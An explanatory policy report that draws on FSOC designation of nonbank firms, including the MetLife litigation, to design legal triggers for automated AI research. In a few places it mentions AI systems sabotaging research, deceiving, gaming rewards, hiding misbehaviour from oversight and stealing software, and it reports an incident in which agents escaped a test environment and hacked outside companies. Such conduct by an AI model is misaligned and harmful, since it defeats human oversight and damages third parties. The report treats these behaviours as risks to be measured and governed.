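# Systemic-importance designation in finance and public health as models for AI research automation triggers

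## What a legal trigger for automated AI research would have to do

A systemic-importance designation is a formal decision that a company or an event could do damage far beyond itself, so that special rules apply to it. The established examples come from finance and public health. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. The Basel standards allow national authorities to require extra capital from banks when credit grows too fast. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an outbreak an international emergency. Researchers and lawmakers are now looking for something comparable for AI research automation, meaning the share of AI research and development (R&D) that AI systems do instead of people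 and the resulting change in the speed of that work.

This automation is well under way but incomplete. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Anyone drafting a law about automated AI research therefore has to specify how much automation counts.

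A trigger is a condition in a law or policy that, once met, brings obligations into force. An indicator is a measured quantity that officials consult when deciding whether the condition is met. A designation is a formal decision that a named company, model or event belongs to a class with special obligations or responses. Suppose a statute requires an AI company to admit government inspectors once computing costs pass 90% of its research budget. The budget share is the indicator and passing 90% is the trigger, so the only thing to decide is whether the accounts are right. Now suppose the duty begins only when a commission designates the company a "highly automated developer" after looking at budgets, staffing and test results. The designation is then the trigger, and the indicators are evidence for it.

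### Fixed thresholds and official judgement

A fixed threshold is predictable, so a company can tell when it is approaching it, and lobbyists have little left to influence once the number is law. But the number is a proxy for a danger that nobody can measure directly, and it can track that danger less well over time, sometimes because companies manage the number. Officials with discretion can consider evidence that the drafters never thought of, but they need time, depend on what companies show them, and face pressure from everyone the decision would burden.

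Either design can fire too early or too late. A premature trigger holds up useful research and makes the next alarm less credible, while a late one leaves no time for safeguards to work. In the simplest model, a premature trigger does harm *C*, a late one does harm *L*, and *p* is the probability that the danger is real. Officials should act once *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). That threshold is 10% if a late trigger does nine times as much harm as a premature one, and 50% if the harms are equal.

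People disagree about all three quantities. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, attributes some of the disagreement to *p*, because people predict different levels of automation and different gains in speed from it. It suggests that a concrete threshold could help opposing camps compromise. This reasoning is attractive because a sceptic who expects AI never to reach the threshold gives up little by accepting it.

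Other designs combine rules with judgement. Under guided discretion, a published formula gives a reference value, and officials may depart from it if they explain why. Under a rebuttable presumption, a company that crosses a threshold counts as meeting the condition unless it shows otherwise.

### What officials could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes fourteen indicators. It divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and it counts any use of AI in these steps as automation, from a hypothesis generator to whole teams of artificial researchers. Some indicators track the pace of AI progress, and others concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human understanding and control the research needs and how much it gets.

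| Indicator | What it records | What a change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Performance at coding, replicating papers, choosing ideas to test | Higher scores: automation is becoming possible, whether or not it has happened |
| Controlled comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | AI alone ahead: more room for automation. Mixed teams ahead: people still add something |
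| Oversight drills | How often safeguards catch an AI system under instructions to sabotage research | Lower detection: weaker capacity for oversight |
| Misalignment tests | Tendencies towards sabotage, deception or gaming of rewards | Stronger tendencies: greater need for oversight |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power that a fixed score requires | Large, lasting gains: AI progress is speeding up |
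| Staff surveys | Speed-ups that researchers report, by task and team | Bigger speed-ups: more automation, and a sign of whether safety teams gain as much as others |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Larger part: more automation, and costlier mistakes |
| Researchers' time | Hours per activity, from tracking software | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI: automation in practice |
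| Defects in AI work | Share of AI outputs with faults, by level of human review | More faults: oversight is falling behind |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | More or worse attempts: greater need for oversight |
| Research staff | Headcount, and the spread of individual performance | Fewer people or a wider spread: possible automation |
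| Use of compute | Split between training, experiments, in-house AI agents and customers | Shift towards in-house agents: more automation |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Higher share: machines may be replacing labour |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take without human approval | Longer list: more automation, and more need for oversight |

The capital share, the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute, looks best suited to a statute because companies already keep the accounts, but it can rise without any change in how researchers work. A company that spends $8 billion of its R&D budget on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If chip prices then rise by half, its compute bill rises to $12 billion and its share to 86%. A bigger training run also raises the share. Chan and colleagues suggest also looking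 at how compute is split, which would help to separate spending on AI agents from spending on training.

Headcount can also mislead in the opposite direction. While AI still needs people for some steps, each person becomes more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until shortly before full automation. More generally, the indicators may not track the speed of research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole goes 1/(1 − *a*) times faster. Research would go twice as fast at 50% automation, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by as much as the first 90% did. Real research also needs computing power and time for experiments, so nobody should expect a hundredfold gain, but a small increase in automation near the top could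 still speed research up a lot, which makes it hard to set a fixed threshold. Chan and colleagues warn that automating one last human task, such as setting the direction of research, could speed progress up dramatically and barely change the indicators.

They also concede that many of their indicators lag behind events, and that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They recommend that outside organisations corroborate the companies' figures, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive ones, such as those on compute use and AI's role in high-stakes decisions.

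Some of the data is already public. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of AI agents relative to labour costs, researchers' time, code and experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Because results vary so much by task, a single percentage for "automation" depends heavily on which tasks it includes.

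### How fast the target moves

The best-known measure of pace is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, gave AI models the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success.

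In March 2025 the horizon stood at about an hour. METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. IFP's plan still used a doubling time of roughly seven months. At that rate the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, while at 3.6 months per doubling it grows about tenfold. At the faster rate, if a designation took a year to complete, the designated model's successors could by then handle tasks about ten times as long.

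The figure describes work whose success is easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to coding, and it is a human task that could delay full automation.

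A statute might simply name a time horizon in hours as its trigger. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the timings as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace that is a little over four months of progress, which would probably be acceptable to a legislator. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a subtler problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps, so thresholds spaced at equal multiples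 would not mark equal increases in difficulty.

The discrepancy is larger between benchmark-based estimates and what companies report about their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own work with estimates derived from METR's data, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam obtained them by converting scores on a general capability index, and he acknowledges the objection that this index may not be the ideal measure. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 amounts to a year and a half, so a trigger based on benchmarks and one based on company records could fire that far apart.

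None of this settles whether automation is speeding up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that question at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central result that capabilities have been advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. IFP notes that independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

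Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which may add to the total research effort and so may produce more capable AI, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow this loop. A legal trigger should therefore be based on the share of work that AI does if the law is aimed at lost human oversight, and on the speed of progress if it is aimed at sudden jumps in capability.

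### What the trigger would switch on

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards against each of these dangers. The proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the paper's co-authors include researchers at Chinese universities and Western safety organisations.

AI agents reach Threshold One, which concerns oversight, when a developer would lose more productivity by giving up agents in its software research than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Before then, the developer should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained, tested and judged safe, and should have tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. No company will run this test, so someone would have to infer the answer from how much code agents write,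 how long a task they can handle and what staff think.

AI would cross Threshold Two if agents could improve quickly, say within a year, enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the training compute of frontier developers and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, developers should promptly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and should have security strong enough to stop both outsiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. Clymer and colleagues allow that AI may never cross this threshold.

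They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and timing is part of what makes them hard to turn into law. They write that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare. At METR's current doubling time, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold in two years. A law that ordered the preparations only when a company crossed the threshold would be far too late, so preparation needs a separate, earlier trigger.

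IFP's plan, which would move resources, responds to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) discusses the incident alongside the letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, whose number later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the option prepared and did not call for a slowdown now. Their stated reason was that,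 because of competition, no company or country wants to slow down alone.

IFP found "pacing" too vague and replaced it with an if-then rule. Officials would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, incentives would steer computing power and talent away from those activities. Those resources could go towards wider use of existing AI, including new applications, or towards research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would draft the thresholds.

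The plan is so cautious that it leaves the hardest parts open. IFP sets no numerical threshold and does not claim that current automation justifies a reallocation. A breach would only prompt officials to consider one. A false alarm would therefore do little harm, but officials would start weighing the decision only after a breach, while the research continued. Pending US bills and AI companies' own safety policies also address automated research, using different definitions.

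### Four questions for any regime

A legal trigger would have to specify what it measures, such as a model's abilities, a company's reliance on AI or the speed of the whole field. These measures can give conflicting results. The choice also determines which companies have duties. If only the first company to cross a threshold has them, its rivals gain from its restraint, which is the problem the letter's signatories described.

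A legal trigger would have to specify who decides whether it has been met. The companies hold most of the evidence, but IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate a shift of resources. It wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year so that those leaders get competent advice. Jurisdiction is also uncertain. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that models used only inside a company, and only for scientific research, may fall outside the Act.

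*How is the decision contested?* A company might accept the figures but dispute what they imply, or argue that a rise in its capital share was caused by chip prices. If the evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot tell who is right. If an appeal suspends the obligations, another doubling can occur every 3.6 months until the appeal is decided.

*How does it end?* Credit booms and epidemics pass, but a company that has automated its research is unlikely to hand the work back to people. A designation that lapsed only when automation fell might therefore never end. The law would need to define how a company could end its designation by reducing the risk, and someone would have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

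## How the US council designates a nonbank financial company

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis of 2007–09, gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council its designation power in section 113. Several companies at the centre of that crisis were not banks and faced looser supervision than banks did. American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, on huge quantities of mortgage debt. As that debt lost value, the buyers demanded collateral that AIG did not have, and the US government committed as much as $182 billion to rescue it. According to the council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), Congress acted because the distress of large, heavily indebted and poorly regulated nonbanks had "devastated the financial system".

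Designation puts a company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which must also set prudential standards for it, such as rules on capital, liquid assets and planning for failure. Only financial companies can be designated, meaning those with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in financial activities. This excludes AI developers, although the council does watch the sector's borrowing. According to minutes from the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2026), one of its committees had recommended by March that the council monitor the debt of the companies that run the largest data centres.

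### Two grounds and a vote

The council can designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. It can also designate a company, even a healthy one, if the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could pose such a threat. Both grounds require only that a threat could arise, so the council does not have to show that a company is in trouble or likely to be.

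Congress also listed ten factors the council must consider. Five concern the company's finances: its leverage, its off-balance-sheet exposures, its dealings with other large financial firms, its assets, and its liabilities, including its reliance on short-term funding. Two concern its borrowers, both in general and in low-income, minority or underserved communities. The others are the character and mix of its activities, whether it owns assets or manages them for clients, and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The council may add any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. Congress set no weights or thresholds, so two councils could faithfully apply the statute to the same company and reach different conclusions.

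Designation requires votes from two thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary. The council has ten voting seats, most held by the heads of financial regulators, so it needs seven votes when full. With nine members serving, the number that attended or sent a deputy in March 2026, it needs six. The Secretary alone can block a designation, and because the president can dismiss the Secretary, a designation that the White House opposes is very unlikely to pass.

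Before the final vote, the company gets a written notice with the council's reasons. It then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which the council must schedule within another 30 days. The council must decide within 60 days after the hearing. In an emergency, the council can waive these steps by the same two-thirds vote and hear the company afterwards. It has never used this emergency power to designate a company.

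### The 2012 thresholds

In April 2012 the council issued guidance that set numerical thresholds, which the statute lacked. The guidance described a three-stage process. The first stage was purely numerical, and a company advanced to the second if it had at least $50 billion in total assets and met at least one of five other thresholds. The table applies these thresholds to an invented company, Calder Finance, which lends to car dealers and has $10 billion of equity.

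| Measure | 2012 threshold | Calder Finance | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets (always required) | $50 billion | $120 billion | Yes |
| Credit default swaps that other parties have written on the company's own default | $30 billion | $12 billion | No |
| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion | $2 billion | No |
| Total debt | $20 billion | $95 billion | Yes |
| Assets divided by equity | 15 to 1 | 12 to 1 | No |
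| Debt due within a year, as a share of assets | 10% | 15% ($18 billion) | Yes |

The two ratios exclude assets that insurers hold in separate accounts for their customers. The council expected fewer than 50 companies to pass the whole screen.

Calder passes, but nothing happens to it yet. In the second stage, staff study it using information that is public or that regulators already have. They sort the evidence into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily others could take over its business) indicate how much damage its failure would do. Leverage, liquidity and existing regulatory scrutiny indicate how vulnerable it is. Suppose staff find that money market funds, which savers treat almost like bank accounts, hold most of Calder's short-term debt, and that few other lenders serve small car dealers.

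In the third stage the council writes to Calder and asks for internal data to assess what Calder would do if the funds refused to renew the $18 billion. Calder has $6 billion in cash, so it would have to sell $12 billion of loans quickly, probably at a loss and while others were selling too. It would also stop lending to dealers. If the council judges that this could threaten the financial system, it proposes a designation, holds a hearing if Calder wants one, and votes.

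Meeting the thresholds in this process triggered an examination, and only the final vote triggered obligations. The council also reserved the right to examine companies below the thresholds, so Calder could not have been sure of avoiding examination by shrinking to $49 billion. This limited the incentive for companies to adjust their figures to stay below the thresholds, but it also removed some of the predictability that numerical thresholds are supposed to provide.

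### The four designations

The council has designated four companies, each because it judged that the company's distress could threaten financial stability. Each had more than $500 billion in assets, over ten times the first-stage threshold, so a slightly higher or lower threshold would have made no difference to any of them.

The council designated AIG and General Electric Capital Corporation, the lending arm of General Electric, on July 8, 2013. AIG was large and had ties to many other financial firms. If its customers had rushed to cash in their policies, it might have had to sell so many corporate bonds and other assets that prices fell for everyone who held them. The council stressed GE Capital's importance as a lender to American businesses and consumers and its heavy borrowing in the commercial paper market, where companies raise money for days or weeks. Money market funds held much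 of that paper, so trouble at GE Capital could have spread to them.

The council next designated Prudential Financial, another insurer, on September 19, 2013. It again described a run by policyholders and a forced sale of assets, along with losses for the company's derivatives counterparties. Two voting members dissented, including Roy Woodall, the council's independent insurance expert, who thought the scenario of a sudden mass withdrawal had little to do with how life insurance works. MetLife, the largest US life insurer, was the last company designated, on December 18, 2014, and Woodall voted against that designation too. The council cited other institutions' exposure to MetLife through its funding agreements and securities lending, and the damage that a rapid sale of its investments could do.

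The insurers' cases show how much designation depended on judgement. Everyone accepted that the insurers were large, but they disagreed about whether millions of policyholders would rush to withdraw their money, as frightened bank depositors do. No indicator in the 2012 guidance could have settled that question. Many policies carry a penalty for early withdrawal, and state regulators can suspend withdrawals, but the council thought a suspension might itself alarm other insurers' customers. There was little historical evidence on insurers of this size, and the only insurance expert with a vote on the council was outvoted.

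The process was also slow. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached the third stage, and the final vote came 17 months later. Even then, many of the requirements that designation was meant to impose did not exist. The Federal Reserve proposed capital rules for designated insurers only in June 2016, after MetLife had won its lawsuit against the council, and never completed them. All four designated companies have since left the list.

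### Three rewrites

The guidance does not bind the council as the statute does, and the council has rewritten it or proposed to rewrite it three times, partly because of a dispute over whether to regulate companies or activities. The dispute began with asset managers. In 2013 a Treasury research office published a study of the risks in their business, and fund companies objected that they manage other people's money and that the investors bear the losses. In July 2014 the council told its staff to focus on products and activities across the industry instead of individual firms.

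The December 2019 guidance extended this preference to every nonbank. The council would first look for risky activities across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It expected to consider individual companies only rarely, for example when no financial regulator had authority over the risky product or practice. It would then designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, and it would estimate how likely the company was to get into distress. The guidance also removed the numerical thresholds and reduced the three stages to two, a preliminary evaluation and an in-depth review.

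In November 2023 the council removed all three of the 2019 conditions. It argued that starting with activities meant waiting for other regulators while a danger grew, and that crises are too unpredictable for a useful cost-benefit analysis. It also argued that Congress had not told it to estimate the likelihood of distress, and that publishing such an estimate might start a run on the company. The council did not restore the earlier thresholds. It put its analytical method into a separate document, the Analytic Framework, which covers vulnerabilities such as leverage and liquidity risk, and how they spread, but sets no cut-off for any of them. The council kept the two stages, and a company gets at least 60 days' notice before the council votes on whether to begin an in-depth review.

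On March 25, 2026, the council proposed to reverse itself again by bringing back the three conditions and withdrawing the Analytic Framework (Federal Register, 2026). American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported that the vote to issue the proposal was unanimous.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical first screen | Yes | No | No | No |
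| Regulating activities comes first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost-benefit test | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate estimate of likelihood of distress | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

The cost-benefit test could decide many cases by itself. Suppose that Calder's collapse would cost the economy $200 billion, and that designation would halve the yearly chance of a collapse and cost a total of $500 million a year. If the chance without designation is *p*, the yearly benefit is half of *p* times $200 billion, which equals the cost when *p* is 0.5%. The council should designate Calder if *p* is 1% (a benefit of $1 billion) but not if it is 0.2% (a benefit of $200 million). Nobody can reliably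 tell 1% from 0.2% for an event this rare. Under the 2023 guidance the council would not need to estimate *p*, because it only has to decide whether Calder's distress, if it happened, could threaten the system.

The council has tried to reduce this problem. It would give ranges, count benefits that it cannot express in money, and assume general financial stress when judging a company's chances of distress. It also wrote that it would not try to show that distress was "reasonably likely". These qualifications are sensible, but they let the council reject or justify almost any designation, depending on whether it favours designation in general. The costs are uncertain too, since the Federal Reserve may write the rules for a company only after the designation. The council asked the public how it should estimate these costs.

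The 2026 proposal also adds a period for fixing the problem. After the preliminary evaluation, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and it would generally expect them to deal with the risk within 180 days. Calder might replace $12 billion of its short-term debt with five-year bonds. Its short-term debt would then fall from 15% of its assets to 5%, and it could pay the remaining $6 billion from its cash if the funds withdrew. This is an off-ramp, a defined way for a company to avoid designation by reducing the risk. It looks like the best idea in the proposal, but it depends on a credible threat of designation if the company does nothing.

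The other additions would take longer to have any effect. If Calder refused, the 60 days' notice, the 180 days for repairs and up to 120 days for the hearing and decision would total almost a year. The search for a solution through other regulators and the in-depth review would add to that. The law firm Debevoise concluded in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. The council kept its emergency power, which could shorten the procedure if enough members agreed to use it.

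### Where the proposal stands

The council unanimously proposed replacing the 2023 guidance, but the proposal does not appear to have become final by early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance remains in force. The public could comment until May 14. The council heard a summary of the comments on July 15 and was still working towards a final text, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which describes the next meeting on September 29, mentions votes on the budget and on earlier minutes but none on the guidance.

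The council is partly responsible for the delay, because in March 2019 it adopted a rule that commits it to public notice and comment before it changes the guidance, a step the law does not require for guidance. The 2023 revision took more than six months from proposal to adoption. The rule gives companies some warning of a change, but it has not stopped successive administrations from reversing each other's changes.

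The FSOC Improvement Act, a bill before Congress, would require the council to consider alternatives before it designates a company. This would turn part of the 2019 approach into law, so a later council could not remove it by rewriting guidance. In March 2026 the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, was still looking ahead to Senate passage (*FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

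### What the inspectors general found

Changes in the guidance may matter less than the long debate about them suggests. The council has not designated any company since MetLife in 2014, during four presidential terms and under three versions of the guidance. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight, a joint body of inspectors general from the council's member agencies that reviews its work, examined part of this period in *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies*, published in July 2026.

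The inspectors general found that the committee responsible for nonbank designations had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation, so the committee had nothing to do. Two other committees had met regularly and monitored the financial system for threats. The inspectors general accepted this explanation and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only while a company was under in-depth review.

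That recommendation would tidy the rules, but it does not explain why the council never selected a company. The audit covers four years under the restrictive 2019 guidance and only about six months under the looser 2023 guidance, which took effect in January 2024, so it cannot show whether the 2019 conditions had kept the council from acting. The inspectors general also declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was sufficient, because the council was about to replace it. Member agencies said in a questionnaire that the process helped the council do its job, but the heads of those agencies sit on the council.

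The council's long inactivity has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps no nonbank was dangerous enough, or regulators dealt with the risks by other means. Or designation may have become so contentious after MetLife's victory that no Treasury Secretary wanted to attempt it. The council designated no company in the year after it removed the 2019 conditions, which is some evidence for the second explanation, but a year is short compared with the 17 months that MetLife's case took.

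### Regulating companies or activities

Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission and votes on the council, opposes the designation power itself. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025), he called nonbank designation "misguided from the start". He said an activist council could use it to punish companies that did not go along with its agenda. In *Remarks At The US Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting* (March 2026), he welcomed the proposal as a step in the right direction. His worry has some basis in the statute, which combines broad criteria with a vote by officials who are mostly political appointees. But the power to block a designation, which only the Treasury Secretary holds, is just as political.

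Industry groups and the council itself rely more on arguments about competition. If the council designates Calder but not a rival that makes the same loans, the rival can charge less because it doesn't bear the cost of the rules. Business then moves to the rival, along with the risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this advantage for undesignated companies among the concerns that preceded the 2019 guidance. A rule on dealer lending would apply equally to both companies. Existing regulators also tend to know their markets better than a council that meets a few times a year. The Investment Company Institute called the proposal more transparent and better tailored, though its members are among the companies with the most to gain from a high threshold for designation.

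Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and his co-authors Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz gave the fullest reply in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019). They argued that the two approaches complement each other and that rules on activities cannot replace supervision of a whole company. Calder, for example, lends to car dealers and borrows for a few weeks at a time. Both activities are ordinary, but combining them on a large scale with little cash in reserve is dangerous, and a regulator that looks at only one of them could miss the danger.

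The council also cannot order regulators to act. Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, it can recommend stricter rules for an activity, but its recommendations are not binding. The 2026 proposal would add a formal letter to ask an agency what it plans to do and by when. This might embarrass a slow regulator but would not compel it to act. When several agencies regulate the same market, each may wait for the others. For some activities, there may be no suitable agency to ask.

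Consumer and environmental groups opposed the proposal on similar grounds. In its *Comment to FSOC*, Public Citizen joined Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club in warning that the proposal would make risky firms harder to designate. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) names the types of company the groups have in mind: insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and private credit firms. State authorities, rather than a federal prudential regulator, supervise insurers. At the March meeting, the council's staff discussed life insurers' growing investments in private credit and reported no material concerns so far.

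The council acknowledged in the Federal Register that starting with activities and weighing costs and benefits may delay action against a threat that designation would address better, but it judged that the gains would outweigh the delay. Whether it is right depends mostly on the kind of risk. Starting with the activity is fairer and probably no slower when many similar firms share a dangerous practice and one regulator has authority over all of them. It makes much less sense when the danger is concentrated in one company, or when the responsible regulator lacks the power to act. In those cases the council could save months by opening a review of the company while it talks to other agencies, which the 2023 guidance allows and the 2026 proposal would discourage.

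## How designated companies challenged the council and left its list

A company that objects to designation can ask for a hearing before the council's final vote, sue afterwards, or argue for release when the council re-evaluates the designation, which it must do at least once a year. All four designated companies had left the list by October 2018, MetLife through a lawsuit and the others through re-evaluation.

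At the hearing, the company tries to persuade the same officials who have just voted to propose its designation. Kress's *The Last SIFI* (the usual term for a designated company, short for "systemically important financial institution") reports that Prudential asked for a hearing and then lost the final vote 7 to 2. MetLife also had a hearing and lost 9 to 1. The hearing still matters because courts generally refuse to consider an argument the company did not first make to the agency. MetLife later lost two arguments partly for this reason.

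After the final vote, the company has 30 days to sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). It can sue in the federal district court in Washington or the one where it has its head office. The judge may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard Judge Rosemary Collyer set out in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). If the council considered the relevant factors, explained its decision rationally and made no clear error of judgement, the judge must uphold the decision, even if she disagrees with it. But an agency may not ignore its own rules or quietly abandon an earlier policy. If the company wins, the court orders the council to rescind the designation.

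In the yearly re-evaluation, releasing a company takes the same majority as designating it, so the company stays on the list if too few members agree to release it. With ten members voting, four could block a release, and the Treasury Secretary could do so alone.

### MetLife's lawsuit

MetLife was the only one of the four designated companies to sue. Its case ended four and a half years after the council's first notice.

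| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 16, 2013 | The council tells MetLife that it has reached the third stage |
| September 2013 to September 2014 | Staff meet MetLife 12 times; MetLife submits more than 21,000 pages |
| September 4, 2014 | The council votes to propose a designation |
| November 3, 2014 | Hearing |
| December 18, 2014 | The council designates MetLife |
| January 13, 2015 | MetLife sues |
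| February 10, 2016 | Oral argument |
| March 30, 2016 | Collyer orders the council to rescind the designation |
| April 2016 | The court unseals her opinion; the government appeals |
| January 23, 2018 | The appeals court dismisses the case at the request of both sides |

The council's written explanation was about 300 pages long, yet Collyer found the process "fatally flawed". She rejected MetLife's claim that its large foreign business made it ineligible for designation, but identified three faults in the council's reasoning. Two were unexplained departures from its own 2012 guidance, and she held that either would have been enough to undo the designation. The third was its refusal to consider costs.

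The council's 2012 guidance set out six categories, three to measure the damage a company's distress could do and three to measure how vulnerable the company was to distress. In one departure from that guidance, the council used all six to judge how much damage MetLife's distress would do, and assumed that the distress would occur. When MetLife objected, the council answered that neither the statute nor the guidance required it to estimate how likely distress was.

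The council might have survived this objection if it had admitted changing its policy. In FCC v. Fox Television (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better. But the council's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed. At oral argument, they added for the first time that the council had explained itself anyway, by saying that an estimate of likelihood would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Collyer ruled that this argument came too late and that the council had written those words about the statute, not its guidance. When the council dropped the likelihood estimate in 2023, it announced the change and gave its reasons.

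The council also departed from its guidance on the size of the damage. In that guidance, it had promised to find a threat only where the disruption would be severe enough to do "significant damage" to the economy. For MetLife, it added up other institutions' exposures without estimating their losses. It wrote, for instance, that the holders of $30.6 billion in securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements "could sustain losses". Collyer wrote that "[a] summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". MetLife wanted the council to subtract $48.7 billion from the exposures to allow for collateral. The council refused because creditors might sell the collateral and push down prices for everyone else. This could well happen, but the council did not estimate the size of that effect either.

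Calder Finance, the invented lender from the previous section, illustrates the difference between exposure and loss. Its short-term lenders have $18 billion at stake. If Calder failed and its assets repaid 90 cents on the dollar, they would lose $1.8 billion. The council would then have to explain which lenders could not bear their share of that loss and how their trouble would spread. In MetLife's case, the council calculated the exposure, the equivalent of the $18 billion, but did not estimate the losses or explain how they would spread.

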